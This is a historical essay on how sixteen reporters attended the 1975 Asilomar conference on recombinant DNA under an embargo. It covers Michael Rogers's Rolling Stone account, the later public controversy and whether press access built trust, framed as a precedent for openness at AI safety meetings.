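# Journalists at the 1975 Asilomar conference and the case for openness in AI safety meetings

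## How reporters were admitted to the 1975 conference

The International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules met on 24–27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, came to decide whether, and under what rules, to resume genetic research that leading scientists had paused the previous summer. Sixteen reporters sat in on the sessions after promising to file no stories until the meeting ended. People who organise or criticise AI safety meetings have since used the conference as a precedent, including on whether to admit the press.

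### The research and the pause

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They cut DNA with an enzyme, insert the piece they want into a plasmid (a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome) and put the plasmid into a bacterium, usually *Escherichia coli*. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the foreign piece along with its own genes. The first version of the procedure needed six enzymes. In 1972 researchers in California found that a newly isolated enzyme, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so that pieces from two sources join easily. Janet Mertz, then a graduate student at Stanford, recalls in the Science History Institute's podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025) that the procedure went from a job for one specialised laboratory to something "a bright high school student might be able to do".

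Researchers hoped to use bacteria to make insulin, among other things, as the zoologist Matthew Cobb notes in *Money and murder* (2025). They also feared creating new diseases by accident, because *E. coli*, which they used in the laboratory, also lives in the human gut. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his group, including Mertz, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a virologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object that cancer might spread like an infection if the bacteria escaped and the viral genes proved dangerous to people. Berg postponed the experiment. Mertz later told Distillations, the institute's magazine, that she had not wanted to create "a monster that killed a million people".

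Nobody knew how likely any of this was. Researchers generally believed that K12, the strain most laboratories used, could no longer live outside the laboratory, but *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that microbiologists worried it might come into contact with its wild relatives in the gut. Many of the people doing the new work had trained in biochemistry and had little experience handling germs.

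Berg then headed a small committee for the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government on science. In July 1974 the committee published a letter, with eleven signatures, asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. People soon called this voluntary halt the moratorium, though the word does not appear in the letter. The letter also called for an international meeting early in 1975.

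The signatories announced their letter at a press conference in Washington on 18 July 1974. Victor McElheny of the *New York Times*, who had heard of the committee a week before it first met in April, had a story in the paper the same day. David Perlman of the *San Francisco Chronicle* wrote one about "A Danger in Manmade Bacteria". Both men were at Asilomar seven months later. Any science reporter who read the newspapers knew beforehand about the meeting and its purpose.

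The meeting had to decide whether to end the moratorium and, if so, which experiments could proceed and under what safeguards. David Baltimore, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran it with Berg, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Maxine Singer. Baltimore told the participants that if they could not agree, there was no one else to appeal to. Cobb says in the podcast that Baltimore also ruled medical uses, commercial uses and biological weapons off the agenda at the start. The group had until noon on the fourth day, when its booking of the site ended.

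### The meeting of January 1973

Two years before the 1975 conference, on 22–24 January 1973, about 100 scientists, nearly all American, met at Asilomar to discuss whether the viruses they handled in the laboratory could give people cancer. The fullest account of both meetings comes from Donald Fredrickson, who from 1975 to 1981 directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Fredrickson (1991) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the organisers of the 1973 meeting made no effort to invite the press. The dispute was still confined to scientists, and the proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA experiments, though Peterson says the participants touched on them.

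Those proceedings did come out as a book, however, and the discussion in it is blunt. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the experiments. The book names both men, and readers could learn a good deal from it about what these scientists thought of risk, though only some months after the conference.

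Reporters attended the 1975 conference, but no proceedings were published. The organising committee had decided in September 1974 that a volume would take too much time and labour, so it made tapes instead. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records that the committee promised participants the tapes would serve "archival purposes only" and asked the Academy to forbid copying or distribution. The committee did publish a summary statement, but the Academy's president, Philip Handler, observed that it was written "only to the cognoscenti in the field". Without the reporters, outsiders would have had very little to read about how the argument had gone.

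### Who got in, and on what terms

Berg asked colleagues for names and drew up the final list of scientists himself. Berg and colleagues describe three kinds of guest: people the session chairmen had picked, people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA work, and experts with useful knowledge of the hazards. They say they limited attendance to allow "the most frank and searching analysis of the potential risks". Admitting sixteen reporters fits poorly with that reason, and the embargo looks like the committee's way of getting both frank discussion and press coverage.

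Accounts differ on how the reporters came to attend. Fredrickson says only that the organisers invited them and that all sixteen accepted the condition, and refers readers to John Lear's 1978 book *Recombinant DNA: The Untold Story* for the arrangements. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who spoke at the conference, also says the organisers invited the press, and counts this in their favour in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978). In the podcast, Cobb says that Berg and the others at first expected an ordinary scientific gathering of people they knew, and that journalists asked to come as word spread. These accounts are compatible if the reporters asked first and the organisers then invited them. GMWatch, a campaign site, says the organisers "eventually" admitted some of the press after critics had complained that the public was excluded, but it offers no evidence for that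 order of events. Neither Cobb nor Fredrickson mentions a refusal, or names any reporter or editor who pressed for entry.

Accounts also differ on the number of reporters. Baltimore announced sixteen on the first morning. Dworkin, who was in the room, gives the same figure, and Fredrickson prints sixteen names. The organisers' report lists 21 people from the "lay and scientific news media" among 155 participants, and it came with an appendix of names and affiliations. The extra five may have been photographers or technicians.

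| Kind of outlet | Reporters on Fredrickson's list |
|---|---|
| American daily newspapers | George Alexander (*Los Angeles Times*), Stuart Auerbach (*Washington Post*), Jerry Bishop (*Wall Street Journal*), Robert Cooke (*Boston Globe*), Victor McElheny (*New York Times*), David Perlman (*San Francisco Chronicle*), Judy Randal (*Washington Star-News*) |
| Scientific and medical periodicals | Graham Chedd (*New Scientist*, and the television series *Nova*), Gail McBride (*Journal of the American Medical Association*), Colin Norman (*Nature*), Cristine Russell (*Bioscience*), Nicholas Wade (*Science*), Janet Weinberg (*Science News*) |
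| Foreign general press and broadcasting | Rainer Flohl (*Frankfurter Allgemeine*), Angela Fritz (Canadian Broadcasting Corporation) |
| Popular magazine | Michael Rogers (*Rolling Stone*) |

Most of the reporters were specialist science writers. Rogers, who was 22 and whose long article became the best-known account of the week, remembers being the only one who was not an established science writer.

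Reporters agreed not to send a story to an editor until the conference was over. Baltimore told the scientists that the press had come "under an agreement not to publish anything until the meeting is complete". The promise was easy to keep because participants slept and ate on the grounds, and Alexander Capron, another of the lawyers, remembers a single payphone there.

In return for their promise, the reporters were admitted to a very technical meeting. The printed programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), lists one talk on public policy on Monday afternoon, one evening session on the law on Wednesday, and the adoption of a statement on Thursday morning. Nearly everything else concerns plasmids, viruses and draft safety guidelines. Baltimore asked the speakers not to simplify for any laymen in the audience. In the foreword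 to Fredrickson's later memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters refers to the meeting's "semi-private character", which seems about right, since the public could not attend and could not read about it until it was over.

### The tape recorders

The agreement about filing had not covered tape recorders. When the reporters switched theirs on at the start of the first session, there was what McElheny describes as "an immediate frozen moment of horror". Stanley Cohen, the Stanford scientist who with Herbert Boyer had first copied recombinant plasmids in bacteria, later recalled feeling edgy and not wanting to talk to the press at all.

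The organisers were already taping the sessions for the archive. Any speaker could ask them to stop while he or she was talking, but nobody did, then or later in the week, so the scientists had accepted a verbatim record. The reporters' microphones, which Fredrickson calls a small forest, raised a separate concern because those tapes would leave with people whose job was to publish. After discussing it, the participants agreed that reporters could record to prepare their stories, but nobody could broadcast any part of a tape.

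This gave newspaper reporters nearly everything they needed, since they use recordings mainly to get quotations right. It put Fritz and Chedd at a disadvantage because they worked for broadcasters. The scientists had agreed to let their exact words be published under their names, but not to let their voices be broadcast. The Science History Institute podcast has since made some of those voices public, playing excerpts from the sessions, including Berg, Brenner and Watson's critics, from recordings that Perlman made.

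### What an embargo covers

An embargo is an agreement that reporters may see or hear something now but publish it only after a set time. It does not limit what they then print or whom they name.

The embargo was useful at Asilomar. On Tuesday evening the working group on animal viruses recommended letting most experiments go ahead under existing rules for moderately dangerous tumour viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis, dissented and wanted the work to wait for safer carriers of the DNA. A day later the group produced a unanimous report that asked for both physical containment (secure laboratories) and biological containment (organisms that could not survive outside them). If Wednesday's newspapers had reported the first version and named the people behind it, they would have found it harder to change their minds. The embargo also meant that neither a daily newspaper nor a fortnightly magazine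 could publish ahead of the other during the week.

The promise also had a drawback. Readers learned what the argument had been about only after the vote, when objections could no longer affect it. The complaint that scientists had shut the public out of the decision stems from this delay. The promise bound only the reporters, so the news still spread all week among the people with the most to gain from it. Capron stood near the payphone after the sessions and overheard scientists telling colleagues at home what they had just heard and urging them to get ready to start work.

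Reporters also could not write about Stanford's patent application on the Cohen–Boyer method, because nobody mentioned it in front of them. Berg had been furious to learn of the application a few weeks earlier, but almost nobody else at the meeting knew about it. Cobb thinks a hostile article about it would have ruined the whole effort, because the scientists would have seemed to be writing rules for their own profit.

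Two other rules often govern meetings of this kind, and people confuse them with an embargo. A remark is off the record if the speaker makes it on the understanding that nobody will publish it. The Chatham House Rule lets participants use what they heard but forbids them to reveal who said it or who attended.

During Tuesday's debate on plasmids, Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium without the kind of restrictions the working group wanted. Singer immediately asked what had changed in six months.

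Under the embargo, a reporter in the chapel could write all of this down on Tuesday and publish it, quoting Watson by name, after the conference closed. Fredrickson quoted the exchange from Rogers's published account.

If Watson's remarks were off the record, the reporter could not print them on Friday or later unless Watson agreed. Hearing them might still help, because the reporter would know what to ask Watson outside the meeting and could print an answer that Watson gave on other terms.

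Under the Chatham House Rule, the reporter could write that same evening that someone at a scientific meeting had called for the moratorium to end, but could not name Watson or include anything that identified him. "A Nobel laureate" would nearly identify him, since by Rogers's count the meeting had two. "A signatory of the 1974 letter" would narrow the possibilities to eleven people. Without his name, the report would hardly be news, because plenty of biologists wanted the moratorium to end and the interest lay in Watson being one of them.

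The embargo could protect scientists from premature headlines, but not from eventually being named in the press. The 1975 participants accepted that risk, some of them unhappily. The organisers held a press conference on Friday 28 February, the day after the meeting closed, and the reporters were then free to publish.

By then, the participants had adopted a provisional statement that ended the moratorium for most experiments, provided that containment matched the estimated risk, and kept a few on hold. They had voted on Thursday by a show of hands, with four or five against, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. On Friday, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The final text, *Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), appeared in *Science* that June,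 and many of its principles went into the guidelines that NIH issued a year later, as McElheny recounts in Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

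## What Michael Rogers and the other reporters published

The promise not to file affected some of the sixteen reporters much more than others. Those from daily newspapers gave up four days of stories from a meeting where the news could change overnight. A weekly such as Science News missed one issue at most. The index in its *90th Anniversary Issue* dates its first report to 8 March, nine days after the vote. The promise hardly affected Michael Rogers, whose article, *The Pandora's Box Congress* (1975), appeared in the 19 June issue of *Rolling Stone*, sixteen weeks after the conference closed.

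### The first stories

Fredrickson describes the first coverage as "generally laudatory, respectful", though he cites no stories. Time's 1977 article *Doomsday* gives almost the opposite account. It says the scientists left Asilomar thinking they had calmed the public, but newspapers then erupted "with scare headlines". It also says newspapers had paid little attention until then, which is an overstatement, since the *New York Times* and the *San Francisco Chronicle* had both reported the July 1974 letter.

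The two accounts may describe coverage by different journalists. Fredrickson is referring to the reporters who attended the meeting, most of them specialists, while the writer for *Time* is referring to the press in general, and most newspapers had nobody at Asilomar. Reporters also seldom write their own headlines.

Fredrickson's description is plausible for the first few days of coverage, if only because of when the daily reporters had to write. At Friday's press conference the organisers had an agreement to announce. A reporter with one story to file after four days of silence would naturally lead with that decision and treat Tuesday's quarrels as background. Similarly, the one-line summary in the Science News index, that scientists "for the first time develop rules restricting investigations" in genetic engineering, is accurate but leaves out the arguments. The magazine returned to the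 subject three more times that year.

Short reports had already caused trouble. In July 1974 *Nature* ran the moratorium letter under the heading "NAS ban on plasmid engineering" (NAS is the National Academy of Sciences), though the signatories had only asked colleagues to hold off voluntarily. The journal also dropped a word from the text, so the letter seemed to rule out work that Ephraim Anderson had been doing for years. Anderson, who ran a public health laboratory in London that dealt with gut infections, wrote to *Nature* at once, wishing the statement "had been presented less pompously". He was still annoyed when he got to California.

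### Rogers's article

Rogers's article about the four days took up nine pages of issue 189, five near the front and four at the back. Much of it describes the people there. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Genetic Engineering* (2009), a reading guide for a bioethics course, recommends the article for its portraits of leading biologists, especially Watson, Baltimore and Berg, and for photographs that are "worth the price of admission".

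The guide is less sure about the tone. Rogers used religious metaphors of the God-scientist and the Garden of Eden, and the guide asks students to decide whether he goes "over the top" and what his obligations were as a reporter. The reference to Pandora in his title has the same problem. In the Greek myth she opens a container and lets every evil into the world, so the title gave readers a negative judgment of the research before they had read about the science.

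*The Frankenstein Patent* (Rogers, 1976), a later piece, gives a fair idea of how he worked. It reports on an appeal over the rights to a living organism. Rogers opens in Schenectady, New York, home of a large General Electric research complex, where a vending machine at the local Holiday Inn sells a plastic slide rule for $1.50 alongside pepperoni and pocket razors. He turns to the law and the biology only after this kind of scene-setting, which a newspaper reporter filing on a Friday afternoon had no room for.

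Scientists and historians took the Asilomar article seriously. Watson kept a clipping, which is in the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Archives' *Rogers, Michael (Rolling Stone)* file with correspondence from 1975 and 1976. Cobb (2025) calls Rogers's coverage "magisterial" in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Rogers collected his *Rolling Stone* reporting on recombinant DNA in a 1977 book, *Biohazard*, which historians have often used instead of the article. Fredrickson lists four early books with detailed accounts of the conference, two of them by reporters who attended, Rogers and Nicholas Wade of *Science*.

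### Tuesday's argument

Berg and colleagues published their four-page summary statement in *Science* on 6 June, thirteen days before the date on Rogers's article. Fredrickson calls it a "lucid, fair description of the conference consensus", and it probably is a fair record of what the majority would accept. But the committee wrote it to set out an agreement, so it does not record who objected, why, or what made people give way. Rogers recorded a good deal of this. Although Fredrickson had the Academy's own tapes, he took his account of Tuesday's liveliest exchanges from pages 62 to 65 of Rogers's *Biohazard*.

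That morning Richard Novick, a microbiologist from New York, presented his working group's long, cautious report on plasmids, which sorted experiments into many classes, each with its own precautions. Joshua Lederberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on bacterial genetics, said he was gravely concerned that the recommendations might end up "crystallizing into legislation". He was objecting to what governments might do with the text, and his objection would have applied even if the group had judged every risk correctly. He had some reason to worry, because the NIH advisory committee later used Novick's report as a template, although its rules were a condition of federal money and not a law. Someone who read only the published statement could not tell that some scientists disliked precise safety rules because they feared Congress.

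Anderson spoke next and asked members of Novick's group to raise their hands if they had experience handling and disposing of organisms "capable of causing epidemic disease". They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had all probably had too little. He then began criticizing the report's grammar.

This exchange, more than anything else in Rogers's account, changes how the official statement reads. Anderson thought that hardly anyone at the conference had spent their career around dangerous microbes, though the public would assume that people who graded the danger of new ones had. A few months later he told an interviewer that the participants were "a bunch of innocents abroad".

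The scene does make the group look less experienced than it was. One of its five members, Stanley Falkow, had medical training and, according to Fredrickson, an encyclopedic knowledge of bacteria. The scene also gives only part of Anderson's view. It shows his contempt for the experts but gives no hint of how he voted. When Fredrickson telephoned him in 1990, Anderson said he had raised his hand for the statement because he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative.

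Watson then called for an end to the moratorium without "categorical restrictions", and Singer asked what had changed in six months. The 1975 statement does not mention that a signatory of the 1974 letter now wanted to drop the pause on terms the statement rejected. Fredrickson does not record an answer to Singer. Cobb quotes a heckle from Watson that may come close to one: "we can't even measure the fucking risks!" He gives no source and does not say which session it came from. The heckle is a better argument than it sounds, because the statement matches safeguards to the estimated risk of each experiment. If nobody could estimate the risk, the levels of safeguard were guesswork. The same ignorance was also the best reason for caution, which is roughly what Sydney Brenner went on to argue.

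Rogers called Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, "the single most forceful presence at Asilomar". Brenner asked whether anyone in the audience believed that the work, at least with bacteria, could be done "with absolutely no hazard". After a pause, he told them they had not come to decide "what's to be done in America next week".

The question was clever because even people who thought the danger was tiny could not say it was zero, and once they conceded that, they had to discuss which precautions were enough. That afternoon Brenner led a session on biological containment. A group who worked on lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, stayed up that night and by morning had a design on paper for a safer version. Biological containment became a central part of the published statement. Rogers adds an account of how Brenner, largely through his own persuasiveness, won a divided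 audience over to it.

### The lawyers' evening

On Wednesday after dinner, three lawyers addressed the conference. Daniel Singer had picked the other two. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) notes that he was the husband of Maxine Singer, a member of the organising committee. He praised the scientists for taking responsibility, then reminded them that the public was paying for the research and would want a say in it. Alexander Capron had listened to three days of technical talks and called them "counter-phobic behavior", the habit of turning to a familiar activity to avoid thinking about a frightening one. He told the audience to expect regulation, and perhaps restrictions.

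Roger Dworkin alarmed the scientists most. He explained negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness, and strict liability, which can make them pay even if they were careful. He acted out the lawsuits that might follow an accident. He also discussed compensation for injured laboratory workers and suggested in passing that the secretary of labor, whose department regulates workplace safety, might have the final say over recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson compares this idea to Banquo's ghost because it kept coming back until the discussion broke up late that night.

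The organising committee then stayed up until morning writing its statement. According to Fredrickson, the lawyers had convinced the scientists that they must unite and show the world they could finish what they had started. Cobb also thinks the participants accepted restrictions because they expected harsher ones from Washington. Grace's case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with risks from AI, lists legal liability and the threat of legislation among the factors that seemed to matter.

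The lawyers cannot fully explain the support for the safeguards, since Brenner had been persuading people to accept stricter containment since Tuesday. But if fear of lawsuits and of Congress was even part of the motive, the public had an interest in knowing. Berg and colleagues justify the safeguards by the possible hazards of the research. Someone who attended the Wednesday evening session could add that many of those who voted for the safeguards the next morning had just heard how they might be sued.

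### The last morning

The committee's draft was ready for participants at half past eight on Thursday. Somebody asked whether they could vote on each paragraph, and Berg said he would prefer something less formal. Brenner pressed for a vote on a single sentence, that work should go on with appropriate safeguards and "the pause is over". It passed by a wide margin. The meeting then stalled over which experiments needed which level of containment, and one man protested that the committee had "prostituted" his working group's careful text.

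The lunch bell was ringing when Berg called for a show of hands on the whole document. Stanley Cohen objected loudly that he could not support something without seeing the wording. He had a point, because people had been amending the draft all morning.

Nobody seems to have kept an official tally, so the record of the vote depends partly on a *Rolling Stone* reporter's count of hands. Fredrickson pieced the vote together from two books, *Biohazard* and John Lear's history, and from what participants told him years later. Two scientists besides Lederberg, Watson and Cohen, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky, told him they had voted no, which makes five, the top of the usual estimate.

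After the vote, the leader of the five Soviet delegates made a short speech about science remaining undivided in a politically divided world. Reporters in the chapel could describe the speech but had no way to check it. According to Cobb, the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and the affable members of that delegation were involved in it.

### What critics made of *Biohazard*

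The fullest contemporary criticism of Rogers is *Gene Envy*, an unsigned review of *Biohazard* published in October 1977 in The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper. The reviewer credits his effort, saying he "struggled through genetics textbooks while other journalists read UPI releases" (UPI was a news agency), and finds his prose clear but too full of climactic metaphors.

The book has no diagrams, photographs or glossary, and the reviewer thinks Rogers gives enough of the wrong scientific details to confuse ordinary readers and too few of the right ones to satisfy a scientist. This matters in a book about risk because readers who cannot follow the biology have to take Rogers's word for how dangerous it is.

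The reviewer's more serious charge is that Rogers saw the dispute as the researchers did. He belittled their opponents, turning them into "nameless clones of recently forgotten sixties radicals", and left the question of who should make the decisions until his last chapter. He also overlooked the money involved, for which the reviewer cites unpublished NIH figures for January 1977 showing recombinant DNA research grants of $528,627 for Harvard and $1,439,676 for Stanford's biochemists. Careers were at stake too. Wallace Rowe, who sat on the NIH advisory committee, said of young geneticists and the new technique, "You're dead if you don't do it."

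The reviewer was plainly on the critics' side, but the charge about opponents has some support in what happened at Asilomar. On Wednesday morning participants received an open letter from a group called Science for the People, which wanted the moratorium to continue until outsiders had a part in the decision. Its nine signers were professional colleagues of the participants and worked at Harvard, MIT and Boston University. They included Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. Fredrickson says that Berg had invited Beckwith, who did not come, and that the conference never formally discussed the letter. A reporter who based his story on the conference debates would have had little to say about the letter, because nobody there argued its case.

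## Whether admitting the press built public trust

Paul Berg thought the reporters were one reason the 1975 conference succeeded. He told Grace that the organisers had brought them in deliberately. Recombinant DNA was already a big story, and he did not want the conference to look like "a secretive meeting of scientists" that produced a conclusion "everybody had to live with". As Berg remembered it, the reporters could ask questions and comment in the sessions, and they joined the scientists' arguments in the evenings. Fredrickson does not mention a reporter speaking in the debates, so they may rarely have spoken there.

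Secrecy was a sensitive subject in early 1975, six months after President Nixon resigned over the Watergate cover-up. In an interview that Grace quotes, Sydney Brenner recalled a general worry that people would ask what the scientists were hiding. He thought very few of the Europeans understood this. He also remembered being the only person who voted to make reporters switch off their recorders when the official tape stopped.

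In a 2004 essay for the Nobel Prize website, quoted by the science blog Sandwalk (2007), Berg wrote of the scientists' achievements, "First and foremost, we gained the public's trust". He thought this was because the warning had come from the people doing the research. He returned to the point in a 2008 essay for *Nature*, writing that scientists had sounded the alarm before any "politicians, religious groups or journalists". He advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to agree with the public on regulation as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

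The strongest argument that admitting the press built public trust is that the people with the most to gain from the research stopped it themselves, told the public why, and then argued about the danger in front of reporters who could quote them by name. They also accepted rules that slowed their own work. If an outsider had exposed the same danger, readers would have had good reason to suspect that the scientists had hidden it. *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), a post on the blog Making Science Public, explains why an audience mattered by treating the scientists' restraint as a speech act, something people do by saying it, "carried out in front of witnesses". People outside the profession had to hear the promise of restraint to be reassured by it.

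Admitting the sixteen reporters explains only part of the public's trust. The signatories of the moratorium letter had announced the danger to the press seven months earlier, and they would have kept the credit for that even if they had closed the conference to reporters.

### The controversy of 1976–78

Any trust the scientists had gained was hard to see over the next three years. They "had only managed to fan" public fear, according to Time. Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings on the new genetics two months after the conference. Some scientists and politicians began to ask whether molecular biologists should police themselves, and one of them remarked that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade".

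The detailed rules were more controversial. In July 1975 the NIH advisory committee met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and overrode a draft by one of its subcommittees. Forty-eight biologists then petitioned NIH, complaining that the new version substantially lowered the safety standards. Critics also objected that David Hogness of Stanford had helped draft the guidelines while doing "shotgun" experiments, in which he cut up fruit fly DNA and put the fragments into bacteria without knowing what most of the genes did. Jonathan King of MIT told Time that this was like "having the chairman of General Motors write the specifications for safety belts".

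NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. That summer the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT. Maxine Singer went there to defend the guidelines, but the city council banned the research for three months and later extended the ban to six. It also set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Tensions also rose in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* says that numerous cities and towns joined the debate and that molecular biology made the front pages of local newspapers for the first time.

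Fredrickson, who ran NIH during those years, writes of "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety". In *Decoding the Great Recombinant DNA Debate*, a review of a 1986 book on the subject, Hardy says many of the scientists involved considered the debate one of the most "anguished and bitter" controversies in modern science.

Berg's recollections fit badly with his claim about trust. In a 2011 interview, he explained how Congress became involved after the guidelines came out. Some critics said the rules were too weak, and others said "we don't trust the scientists". He may have meant in 2004 that trust came later, after years without an accident. That is easier to believe, but it would mean the safety record probably deserves more credit than the press arrangements of February 1975.

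The dispute also put some scientists off speaking in public. In a 1985 publication quoted by Grace, one official said many scientists had sworn never again to take "such an open, responsible position", and another said Singer had vowed to stay away from public policy for a hundred years. She did not keep the vow. Distillations describes an interview from about 1976 in which the journalist Jim Lehrer asked Berg whether he had any regrets. Berg grinned slightly and declined to answer. David Baltimore was still defending the decision decades later, arguing that society could have blocked the research if scientists had not been honest with it.

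### Whether a closed meeting would have gone worse

None of this shows that admitting reporters was a mistake. People in Cambridge were arguing about laboratories in their own city, and would probably have done so whatever had happened in California. The new rules may even have made local disputes more likely. They required secure facilities for some experiments, and Fredrickson says many participants had to ask their universities for them when they got home. A city council can notice a new high-security laboratory much more easily than an experiment on an ordinary bench.

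Closing the meeting could also have damaged public trust. The newspapers already knew about the conference, so critics of scientists regulating themselves could also have objected that they did it in private. Robert Pollack, whose telephone call led Berg to postpone his experiment, had warned in 1971 against doing the riskiest experiments "in secret" and announcing them afterwards at a press conference. A closed meeting followed by a press conference would have looked similar.

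The closed meeting of January 1973 is a poor comparison with the 1975 conference. It caused no public outcry, but hardly anyone outside the profession knew about it, and its participants were not deciding whether to lift a ban that newspapers had reported.

Time suggests that scare headlines frightened people. If so, that is an argument for admitting more reporters, since most newspapers had nobody at the conference. But it also shows that sixteen well-informed journalists could not set the tone of coverage for the whole country.

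In September 1973, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni wrote an editorial in *Science* about a recent poll on public attitudes to institutions. According to Fredrickson, he concluded that friends of science had no grounds for "hysterical alarm". So trust in science had not collapsed before the conference, and the organisers had less of it to win back than Berg's account might suggest. The General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their confidence in the scientific community since 1973, found that roughly four in ten had a great deal of it throughout the decade. That share showed no lasting jump after 1975 and did not collapse during the fight over Cambridge.

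Those figures are evidence against a large rise or fall in public trust. They cannot show whether admitting reporters affected trust, because the question covers all of science, from medicine to the space programme, and many people who answered it had probably never heard of Asilomar. A better test would have been to ask the same people about recombinant DNA before and after February 1975. It would also help to compare coverage over the next two years in newspapers that sent a reporter and newspapers that did not. Without such evidence, Berg's narrower claim that the reporters protected the conference from looking secretive is plausible, but his broader claim that the scientists gained the public's trust is much weaker.

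### Why Congress passed no law

People who call the conference a success often judge it by something other than trust. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, point out that the United States avoided restrictive national legislation and say scientists benefited in the long run from having been forthright. But Congress can pass or drop a bill whether or not it trusts the people the bill would affect.

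In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced a series of bills to regulate the research. Berg spent a lot of time in Washington trying to stop them. He remembered a senator from Arkansas who told the Senate that he had never got through high-school chemistry. The senator nonetheless believed the research was "the most dangerous work ever undertaken in this country" and wanted to prohibit it. None of the bills became law.

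In the 2011 interview, Berg attributed the bills' failure to money rather than trust, specifically to "the founding of Genentech and the first phase stock issue". He said that once legislators could see an industry coming, banning the research looked self-defeating. The dates support only part of this explanation. Genentech, one of the first companies set up to use recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976, so the prospect of an industry could have influenced Congress in 1977. But the company did not sell shares to the public until October 1980, too late to have affected the bills, which were already dead.

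Scientists were also lobbying hard. Singer wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation", and she and other prominent researchers testified against the federal bills. Meanwhile, the research was starting to look safer. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, experts concluded that researchers were unlikely to accidentally turn the K12 strain of *E. coli* into a dangerous gut germ. NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978.

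The 1975 conference probably did help in one way. The NIH guidelines had grown out of it, so opponents of a new law could say that the research already had rules. They could have said the same even if the organisers had kept every reporter out.

### The letter from Science for the People

Press access lets people read about a decision but doesn't give them a say in it, so lifting the embargo would have let the public read about the arguments sooner without letting them take part in the meeting.

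Fredrickson quotes an open letter from Science for the People, which the conference never formally discussed. Its signers, King among them, said that decisions about the research "must not be made without public participation" and that they did not believe molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone".

Harold Green, a Washington lawyer, had made a milder version of the same point on Monday. He praised the participants for the moratorium but told them that the government would ultimately decide the policy. The other lawyers repeated the point on Wednesday night. The letter differed in its request that the public be involved before the research resumed. That would have prolonged the moratorium, and many people in the room were desperate to get back to work.

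Most of the signers worked at Harvard and MIT, and the dispute in Cambridge began the next year over research at those two universities. The conference probably contributed to the dispute by ignoring the signers, but Cambridge probably also had an unusual number of biologists who were ready to explain the risks to a city council.

Cambridge then tried what the letter asked for, and the result is more useful than the letter itself. After months of evidence, the review board recommended in early 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additional safeguards, and the council accepted this. Most of the board's members were not scientists, yet they had studied a difficult technical question and reached a conclusion close to the experts'. Researchers in one city lost about half a year. This is only one case, and the board started from guidelines that scientists had already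 written, but it is hard to keep arguing that the public could not have coped.

In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) goes further and argues that when scientists govern themselves in this way they may win "public acquiescence" and protect their independence for a while, but that in the end the practice "has engendered reactive distrust". Acquiescence is the right word, because poll numbers can stay steady whether people are satisfied or merely unable to object. It would be difficult to work out how much of the later distrust goes back to the 1975 conference, because fifty years of arguments over genetically modified crops, embryo research and much else have also affected what people think of biologists.

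### Whether the right people decided

The organisers' answer was that a technical question needed technical people. Both Berg and Baltimore told Grace that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific matters. Baltimore said the participants had some expertise in the questions they were discussing. Berg contrasted this with later meetings on embryonic stem cells, where people disagreed about when life begins and talked past one another. The argument has some merit, because a member of the public could not have told the conference whether K12 survives in the human gut, or helped design a safer virus on Tuesday night.

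But the answer works only if the conference had the right experts, and Sheldon Krimsky thought it did not. His 1982 history of the controversy, *Genetic Alchemy*, lists the limits of the conference as a way of making policy: most participants came from fields that stood to benefit from the research, few came from the health sciences, and nobody represented environmental interests. Krimsky suggested that the organisers could have asked professional bodies in infectious disease and immunology for names, invited papers from anyone who had studied the risks, and approached groups concerned with safety at work. He conceded that they might then have lost control of the discussion, which he thought was their main worry. Philippe Kourilsky, who voted against the statement, also thought the conference lacked "ecologists with a global point of view".

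This criticism is stronger than the demand for public participation because it rests on the organisers' own standard. If the danger was an infection that might spread from a laboratory, specialists in infectious disease also counted as technical people. Ephraim Anderson had said much the same from the floor.

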